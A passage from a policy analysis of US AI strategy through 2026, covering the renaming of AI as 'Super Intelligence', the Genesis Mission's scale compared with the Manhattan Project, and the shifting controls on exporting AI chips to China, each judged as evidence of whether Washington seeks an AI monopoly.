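The written terms are much milder. Participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out using that part of the order to create a licensing requirement. The stated reason for choosing early partners is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the order lists rural hospitals and community banks among the operators that need better defences. Nothing in the order would keep a finished model off the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of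 the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked as an obstacle to American leadership. By 2026, such a policy could count as part of American dominance.

### What earlier governments wrote

American officials wanted to stay ahead of China in AI well before Trump's second term. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its final report in 2021 that America's "technological predominance" was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. Half of the report is about winning the technology competition. The commission recommended export controls on chip-making equipment and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also asked Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year, to reach $32 billion in 2026.

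"Predominance" is nearly a synonym for dominance, but a lead of two generations is a limited aim. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped that limit. He said that being a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". That goes further than any sentence in Order 14179. Three weeks after Sullivan's statement, the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China.

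Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 uses gentler language. Its title refers to advancing American "leadership" in AI, and its text refers to "strategic competitors" where Trump would write about adversaries. But Biden told agencies to attract foreign AI experts, protect American companies from spies, and test advanced models with developers' consent, all of which would have fit in the Action Plan.

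The larger difference was the limits Biden accepted. He tied American leadership to safe, trustworthy AI, and an accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 he and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should keep that control. Such promises are hard to verify, but they at least showed a rival that the United States would discuss restraint.

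The word "dominance" was new as the official goal in January 2025, and Trump's documents contain less about restraint than earlier ones. But the US already wanted to be ahead and was already denying China advanced chips. A Chinese planner who judged the threat by chip controls would date it to October 2022, when the American government was still talking about leadership, so the word "dominance" is a poor measure of American aims.

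### "Super Intelligence" and the company accord

Trump proposed a new name for AI to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then informally polled his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, on whether to call it "super" or "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc found no other consultation mentioned in the order. Politico described the change as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

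The Federal Register published the order, number 14434, on 2 October. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running record of what followed, quotes its central instruction that the executive branch must use the new terms and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old ones "in any applicable setting". Existing regulations, contracts and reports keep their wording. The legal definition is also unchanged for now, and Kratsios had until 28 November to propose a new one. Every statute will keep referring to AI until Congress passes the new definition. In *AI by any other name*, Dickey advised companies to prepare for two vocabularies that may describe the same systems.

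On the day of the order, Trump also signed an accord with six technology leaders, whom Stanciuc lists as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. According to Deadline, Trump praised the companies for signing something "morally binding", which presumably means no court could enforce it. The White House had not posted the text by the evening of 5 October. In December it announced that the six companies would create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

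The president and the heads of six of America's most important AI companies signed a document about superintelligence. The commitments the White House has described would not let the state steer the companies' work or take control of the results. Auditors and safety teams are more likely to slow the companies down than to speed them towards AGI. From abroad, however, the document could look like the start of a national programme.

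The term "Super Intelligence" is also easy to misread. In October a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told Silverman (2026), in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI*, that the United States was "the world leader in Super Intelligence". Under the legal definition, which includes even spam filters, she meant only that America leads in AI, which few people would dispute, but under the usual definition she meant that America is ahead in building machines cleverer than any human. A Chinese translator would naturally render the phrase as *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the Chinese title of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that could take control of humanity's future, so few readers of the translation would guess the legal meaning.

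Trump has also applied the term to China. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said that Xi was "all in to SI", and that he would accept guardrails if they did not leave the United States in a "deep second position", according to Inside the Suits. Taken literally, the remark about Xi meant that China was racing to build superintelligence, similar to Jacob Helberg's claim about AGI two years earlier, but Trump may have meant only that Xi was enthusiastic about AI.

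Trump's explanations do not resolve the ambiguity. Giella reported that on 4 December he called the new name "much more accurate" and said the technology "might be too super" at times. That sounds like a claim about what the technology can do, regardless of the order's definition.

A foreign analyst who knows about the order can discount the words, but would still find it harder to spot a real superintelligence programme, if one ever began, because its name would not stand out. On 2 October the government's AI website used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October "AI" had gone and the site's title was "America's Super Intelligence Initiatives". Inside the Suits also notes that the White House's fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", as if that administration had also worked on superintelligence.

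The new vocabulary also makes it harder to reassure a rival. Suppose the US government had no project to build superintelligence and its diplomats wanted to tell China so. In the official language, they would now be saying that the government had no AI projects at all, which everyone knows is false. They would first have to explain that "Super Intelligence" does not mean superintelligence, and a suspicious listener might wonder why the government chose that name.

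## Whether the Genesis Mission is a Manhattan Project for AGI

The Genesis Mission isn't a programme to build AGI. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project in the first paragraph of the order that created it, and wrote there of "a race for global technology dominance", but the rest of the order is about helping scientists use AI. In its first year the mission paid for research on fusion reactors, enzymes and geothermal wells, and at the end of that year its director was still asking Congress for more money. However, the mission includes nuclear weapons work, and one of the computers planned for it could train a leading AI model, so a rival has some reason to watch it.

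### What the order tells officials to do

In the text printed by the Federal Register, Trump defined the mission as an effort to accelerate "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". He told the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform", a shared system of supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets and robotic laboratories. The platform would run scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on data from a particular field, such as chemistry or plasma physics. It would also run AI agents to test hypotheses and carry out routine research, often with the help of these models.

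Suppose a team wants a metal that can survive for decades inside a nuclear reactor. A foundation model trained on old test results estimates how a million possible alloys would behave. An agent picks the 50 most promising and runs slower, more exact simulations of them. Robots then make and test the best five, and the model learns from the results before the next round. Scientists already do all of these things, and the platform is supposed to let them do it much faster. The finished system might be superb at finding alloys, but it couldn't do unrelated work such as accounting.

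The Secretary also had to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields including manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. General intelligence is not among the named fields, and the order mentions neither AGI nor China. Trump set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the White House a list of at least 20 challenges | The department published 26 on 12 February |
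| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available federal and industry computing | Internal task |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | Internal task |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Internal task |
| 270 days (21 August) | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge | The department had unveiled the platform by November |

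The list of challenges seems to have been on time. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) records its publication 80 days after the order, and the White House had 30 days to review the list after the Secretary sent it. The order did not require the department to publish the inventories and reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials finished them on schedule. As the later deadlines approached, an official promised results "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

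Much of the order concerns outside partners. The Secretary has to write standard agreements for sharing data and models with companies, and settle who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. Outsiders who use the platform must pass the "highest standards of vetting" and follow the rules on classified information and exports. These conditions would keep out many Chinese scientists, but they are fairly ordinary for the Energy Department, whose laboratories have designed nuclear weapons since the 1940s.

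A short clause requires Kratsios, as Trump's science adviser, to look for opportunities for international collaboration. Japan became the first foreign partner, in a deal the Department of Energy valued at $1 billion. Foreign partnerships don't rule out a bid for monopoly, since the Manhattan Project had them too. The department's decision to release some of its scientific models with open weights is better evidence against one, because Chinese laboratories can download them.

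### The first year's projects

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced its first $320 million for AI in science, mostly for national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In a much larger competition that followed, it chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The largest award is $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run.

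By October the total had reached 297 projects. The latest included 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion machine. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to help engineer hardier crops. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design chips that can withstand radiation and extreme cold. These awards average about $13 million each, while AI companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run, so none of these teams could afford to train a leading general model with its grant.

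The mission's overall goal is also unlike a race to AGI. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, wants to double the productivity of America's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" within ten years, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). That is very ambitious, since it would take growth of about 7 per cent a year, but one country reaching the goal first would not make the others lose. China could double its own research productivity over the same decade without preventing the United States from doing so.

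### Computers and nuclear weapons

The department's computer purchases matter more to a rival than the grants do. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, it is working with Nvidia on Equinox, a machine with 10,000 advanced AI chips, and its successor, Solstice, with 100,000, according to Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*. Power Magazine reported that Solstice should arrive in 2027 and would be the world's largest cluster devoted to science. AMD and HPE are building another cluster at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee.

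The magazine describes two uses for the machines. One is to train surrogate models, which learn to imitate a slow physics simulation and give approximate answers in a fraction of the time. The other is to customise the most advanced existing AI models to do better at physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. This second use depends on private companies, which at present build those models.

Some of the Genesis Mission's work is for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains American warheads, and three of the 18 challenges described in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) involve it directly. In one, the NNSA and the Pentagon will use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. In another, the NNSA will automate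 the testing of new materials for the nuclear arsenal. It will also use AI to trace nuclear material, or the debris from an explosion, to its source. FedScoop listed weapons design among the additions that brought the number of challenges from 26 to 33.

Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said at the launch that the agency would use AI to help keep "an unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Chinese military planners will notice this. But American weapons laboratories have used some of the world's fastest computers to simulate warheads since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and AI is a natural next step. If AI works for this, the United States will make bomb parts faster. China could use its own AI for the same purpose,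 and any Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike could still destroy American cities.

### How much of the $5 billion was new

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced that more than 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The White House did not say how much of this was new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee the same day that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

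Some agencies gave their own figures. The American Institute of Physics reported those for the Pentagon, the Energy Department and NASA in *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The other two come from the National Institutes of Health's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

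| Agency | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | More than $1.5 billion | $200 million from the 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from 2027, which Congress had not yet passed |
| National Institutes of Health | More than $1.2 billion | Money already committed in 2026 or planned for 2027 in related fields |
| Energy Department | More than $250 million | The department's existing budget |
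| Interior Department | About $110 million | The 2025 and 2026 budgets |
| NASA | More than $100 million | An estimate for "the next few years" |

These add up to about $3.2 billion, and very little of it is clearly new. The NIH counted research that was merely "aligned" with the mission's challenges. The Interior Department included the 2025 budget year, which ended almost two months before Trump signed the order. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the Energy Department's Genesis awards came from its regular budget and continued work it was already funding. Some of the rest came from the tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, before the mission existed.

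By November companies had offered help worth $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That was about three times the $800 million or so that the Department of Energy (2026) had announced in July. Much of the help is computing time, access to models and credits for using them. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in credits, which would probably cost it less than that to provide. The companies also have a commercial reason to help, since scientists who learn to work with a particular model may keep paying for it.

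The White House asked for $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. Gil told Wilkinson that month that a shortage of money was limiting the mission's impact. He called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" that couldn't reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

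### The dispute over diverted research funds

Some physicists suspect that Genesis is growing at their expense. In April, Almeida (2026) wrote in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had learned in March that their programmes would lose about a third of their 2026 money. According to Almeida, Congress had kept the department's science budget roughly steady and officials were moving money to AI. Almeida's article is a blog post on the website of a company that helps people apply for grants, so it is weak evidence on its own. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research money to the mission.

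It is easier to show that the White House wants to shift the money. Its 2027 budget request would have cut the main research programmes of the department's Office of Science by $890 million, or 34 per cent, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), which lobbies for research universities. Fusion was the only major field not cut. When the department reorganised its offices in late 2025, scientists told the journalist Adrian Cho that the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of physical science, might shrink and be left with research nobody else wanted.

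The two criticisms of Genesis would lead a foreign planner to different conclusions about American resolve. If agencies mostly relabeled old grants, the government gave up almost nothing, and the $5 billion is a weak signal. If officials took a third of the nuclear physicists' money, they sacrificed other research for AI and accepted a fight with influential scientists. That would be a stronger signal, though of a determination to put AI into laboratories rather than to build AGI.

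### Beside the original

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. The $5 billion for Genesis is about a seventh of that, even including earlier funding.

A comparison by share of the economy is fairer, because America is much richer now. In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project spent about $0.9 billion when the country's gross domestic product (GDP) was about $224 billion:

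- Manhattan Project in 1944: $0.9 billion ÷ $224 billion = 0.4 per cent of GDP.
- Genesis, if agencies spent all $5 billion in one year: $5 billion ÷ $32,000 billion = 0.016 per cent of GDP.

By this measure the Manhattan Project was about 25 times larger, and the true ratio is higher because the $5 billion covers more than one year. To match the wartime share, Congress would have to give Genesis almost $130 billion a year. The Senate committee's $468 million is less than 0.5 per cent of that.

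| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4 per cent | Below 0.02 per cent |
| People | About 130,000 at the peak, most of them building and running factories | About 40,000 laboratory staff to draw on, most with other work |
| Purpose | An atomic bomb | 33 challenges, from childhood cancer to the electricity grid |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | Mostly public, with classified weapons work |
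| Command | One general with control of money, sites and security | An Energy Department official, with other agencies keeping their own budgets |
| Time | Less than three years from General Groves's appointment to Hiroshima | At least ten years |

The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the first test. The Genesis Mission held a summit that anyone could watch online, and the department publishes the names of the projects it chooses. Its work on warheads is presumably much less open, but inviting 142 universities to take part would be strange if the mission were a secret race for AGI.

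The difference in purpose is just as important. Groves's scientists pursued several methods at once because nobody knew which would produce enough uranium or plutonium, but every method was meant to lead to a bomb. A Genesis team that finds a better enzyme doesn't help the team modelling bridges. Most of the 297 projects could fail without affecting the rest, which suits a research portfolio but not a crash programme.

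Groves could also give orders. Kratsios provides "general leadership" of Genesis, which under the executive order mostly means coordinating agencies and issuing guidance. Gil runs the daily work but cannot make NASA or the NIH spend their money on it. A president who wanted AGI before anyone else would probably not organise the effort this way.

The comparison fits in one respect, because the Manhattan Project created Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the laboratory that became Argonne, and the Energy Department inherited them. Trump mentioned these origins in his order. The department's leaders have an obvious reason to recall their most famous success when they ask for money, so the analogy may be mainly about the department's history.

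### The companies spend far more

More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium. About 4 per cent went to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The nearest equivalent of those plants in AI is the data centre, and American companies own nearly all of the largest ones.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, or about $1.8 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend as much as the entire $5 billion federal commitment in less than three days. Their planned spending for the year equals about 2 per cent of American GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's share in 1944.

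The companies spend less than $650 billion on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, because much of that money pays for ordinary cloud services and for running existing models for customers. Even if only a twentieth went to developing frontier models, that would be more than $32 billion in a year, over six times the whole federal commitment to Genesis. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raise and spend billions more.

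Technology also flows in the opposite direction from how it did in the 1940s, when Groves's staff gave contractors secret designs and told them what to build. Genesis researchers use models that companies have already built, which the companies can offer through the cloud without handing over the weights. Gil has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The government has to rely on companies for the best models, so it is not ahead of them in a race to AGI.

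A Chinese planner who sees the companies as the national programme will find this less reassuring. On that view, the United States is already spending a far larger share of its income on AI than it ever did on the bomb, and it hardly matters that little of the money is federal. But no one is in command of this spending. The companies are competing with one another and selling to foreigners, and the Genesis order gives no official the power to stop them.

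### The best case for suspicion

The planner could accept all of this and still worry about what Genesis might become. The Manhattan Project grew out of a small advisory committee whose first research grant, in 1940, was $6,000. Three years later the army was building factories the size of towns. A small budget today is therefore weak evidence of what a frightened government might spend after a breakthrough, or after a rumour of one in China.

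Genesis would give such a government a useful start. It connects 17 national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites, and it has agreements with leading AI companies. Some of the laboratories' staff are used to working on secret weapons. The NNSA has also selected a contractor for an AI data centre at Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina, according to an announcement listed by AIP. Satellite photographs of that site could understandably remind people of the Manhattan Project.

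The wording of Trump's order also offers some support. It defines the mission as applying AI to science, but it also refers to a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Agents that can run chemistry experiments might, with some changes, run AI experiments. Many AI researchers expect AGI to come from AI that does AI research, so a programme to automate science could contribute to AGI without mentioning it.

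Solstice is the most concrete reason for concern. Nvidia gives its speed as 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is a best-case figure, but a training run at a tenth of that speed would still perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, the largest known American run of 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Solstice could repeat in about 12 days at that rate.

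So the government will soon own a computer that could train what was recently a leading model, but that would not give it a lead. xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 older chips in 2024, and companies will have moved well beyond Grok 4 by the time Solstice is running. Training a frontier model also takes engineers who have done it before, and most of them work for the companies. If the president decided to race for AGI, the quickest way would be to pay those companies or take control of them rather than start again at Argonne.

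A government that wanted an AGI monopoly might well create something like the Genesis Mission, but so would one that wanted cheaper nuclear power and better drugs, and it would have more use for the mission. This is the strongest reply to the suspicion that Genesis is a bid for monopoly. The mission should therefore barely raise a rival's estimate that such a bid is under way. But it should lead the rival to expect less warning of one, because the laboratories, computers and contracts with companies would already exist if Washington later decided to seek a monopoly.

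### What would turn it into an AGI programme

Making AGI a goal of the Genesis Mission could require only a small legal change. Trump told the Secretary of Energy to review and update the list of challenges every year to reflect "emerging national needs" and the administration's priorities. The Secretary could try to add "build a general AI system" during a review, without waiting for a new executive order. So far the additions have been in fields such as space data and the industrial use of biology.

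Money would be harder to find. By industry estimates, a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs around $50 billion to build and fill with chips, ten times the federal commitment to Genesis. Unless the companies lent their own data centres, Congress would have to approve spending on that scale, and it has so far refused to approve $1.2 billion.

The department could begin more cheaply by reserving most of Solstice for one general model, though it would have to take the computing time from hundreds of research teams. It could go further by hiring or borrowing engineers from the leading companies and obtaining the weights of their best models, so that the laboratories could continue training those models instead of only using them.

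An AGI programme would probably also become less open. The department might stop publishing model weights, exclude university teams from the main project and classify work that had been public. If it did all this while devoting most of Solstice, a 100,000-chip computer, to a single general goal, the mission would be hard to explain as a science programme. Solstice is due in 2027, and how the department divides the computer's first year of computing time will be much better evidence of the mission's purpose than the mission's name.

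## Whether US policy withholds advanced AI from rivals or sells it to them

The United States does both. Chinese companies cannot legally buy its newest AI chips or the best chipmaking machines, but since December 2025 the Commerce Department has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of slightly older chips to them. Washington has changed direction so often that its policy does not look much like a settled plan to keep China out for good. Still, withholding technology from rivals is the one element of a monopoly bid that the United States plainly practises, and in December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the restrictions.

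### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American technologies need an export licence, based on the product, its destination, its user and its intended use. BIS measures AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China.

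A company that needs a licence to export a chip may still get one. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly every application, while under case-by-case review they weigh each on its merits. Washington can therefore go from blocking nearly all sales of a chip to allowing them without removing the licence requirement.

The controls also reach foreign factories through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading maker of advanced AI chips, uses American software and tools, so it cannot make such a chip for Huawei without American permission.

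Controls on chipmaking machines could do China more lasting harm than controls on chips, because blocking a machine denies China every chip the machine would have made over many years. The machines also need spare parts and specialist engineers, so a ban on servicing would gradually disable factories that China already has.

### Four years of reversals

Joe Biden's administration took the first three steps in this table and Trump's took the rest:

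| Date | What Washington did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and for advanced chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Added the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and more tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a still weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
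| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promised licences for the H20 | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

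The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to rationing advanced AI for the whole world. Companies in 18 close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have stayed shut out. The rule also covered closed model weights, the trained model files that developers keep private, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Its stated purpose, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised it, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying anyone who accepted certain safety and security conditions. That would have shared advanced AI among countries Washington approved, rather than creating a US monopoly. Biden's officials wrote the rule while speaking of leadership, and Trump's officials dropped it even though they speak of dominance.

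Trump's officials then tried selling chips to China. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, but that the United States would not sell them even its third-best chip. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell them the H200, which was only one generation behind the best, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The government would probably not have made that deal if it expected computing power to decide which country prevailed.

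Washington had also just traded away an export control. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, Washington agreed to suspend its rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its own new controls and to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to American users, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The US suspension ran to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register. American officials evidently valued a steady supply of minerals more than the ownership rule, and the deal showed that China can retaliate against US export controls by restricting those minerals.

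The level of Washington's limit matters as much as the direction of each change. In 2023 Nvidia's best chip was the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, so a chip just under the limit of 4,800 could be 30 per cent as fast. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which reduced that figure to 13 per cent. If officials never raise the limit, the chips China may buy fall further behind with every generation, and a policy of delaying China gradually becomes one of excluding it. By allowing the H200, Trump raised the figure to 44 per cent. On this measure, too, his policy has been further from a monopoly bid than Biden's.

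### How many chips China received

Companies asked for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover chips including the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military.

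Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters' sources later said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

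A rough calculation, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, suggests that 10,000 H200s would need about four years to repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest known American run of 2025. All 879,000 approved chips would need about 17 days, if one company owned them and could link them together. Washington approved enough chips for China to reach the American frontier of 2025, but the chips known to have arrived would not bring any one company close to it.

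The January 2026 rule required sellers to certify that American customers had enough chips, submit the chips for testing in the United States, and check who would use them, including remotely, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubted that there had been any serious security review, because more than 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The four companies' share was 31 per cent, or 272,000 chips, but this counts chips approved for sale rather than chips delivered.

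The approvals are better evidence of American intentions than the number of chips delivered, because they show what officials were willing to let China have. A government intent on monopoly would not have granted them. But a planner in Beijing who cares about capabilities has to count the chips that arrived, and US permission did not lead to a reliable supply.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a Blackwell chip may be able to use one in Malaysia, either by renting computing time remotely from a foreign data centre or by owning a foreign subsidiary that buys the chips. Quartz (2026) reported that Washington's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule may have let such subsidiaries buy Blackwells without licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that any company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates, and that this had been so since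 2023 (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or a little over 330 B200s. The largest American training clusters have 100,000 chips or more. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power for modest research, but not enough to train a leading model.

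The drafters anticipated some ways of evading the rule. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also applies to owners who start renting to Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

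BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. In the same year, one part of the government was approving chips for Tencent while others were writing rules to stop Tencent from renting them. This looks more like a disagreement that the security officials had begun to win than a single strategy, though one strategy could include both policies if officials thought 10,000 visible chips in China were safer than 100,000 rented ones elsewhere.

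### The bills before Congress

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three bills on chip exports into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

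- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

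House Republicans then published the text of the defence bill. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti on 9 December, it would require the Commerce Department to deny every licence for the most advanced chips to China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. China could still buy other controlled chips, up to half the volume that US customers receive. Such a large allowance suggests that the policy is not a bid for monopoly, although the allowance would shrink as American buyers moved to newer models if officials counted only current sales.

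Congress considered a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025, but dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. By late 2026 lawmakers were angry about smuggled Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing. Nvidia's standing had changed much more in that year than China had. This supports the domestic reading, in which denial depends on who has influence in Washington. It also means Beijing cannot count on those who favor selling to stay in charge.

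### Who receives American AI

While it restricts China, Washington is trying to supply most other countries. Trump's July 2025 export order lets the government use diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees to help groups of American companies sell complete AI packages abroad, though the companies must still obey export controls. Even when BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it affirmed a commitment to "the global adoption of American technology".

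The Gulf states have gained most visibly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips. Over the next six months it approved more than ten times as many chips for China, though these were older models.

Countries in between have less certain access. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there could be diverted to China. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt, so Microsoft can build a cluster in Malaysia without the US licence that a Malaysian company would now need. The rule favours American market share at least as much as it protects secrets, and it is hard to reconcile with Michael Kratsios's promise in New Delhi that countries could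 own the infrastructure they bought.

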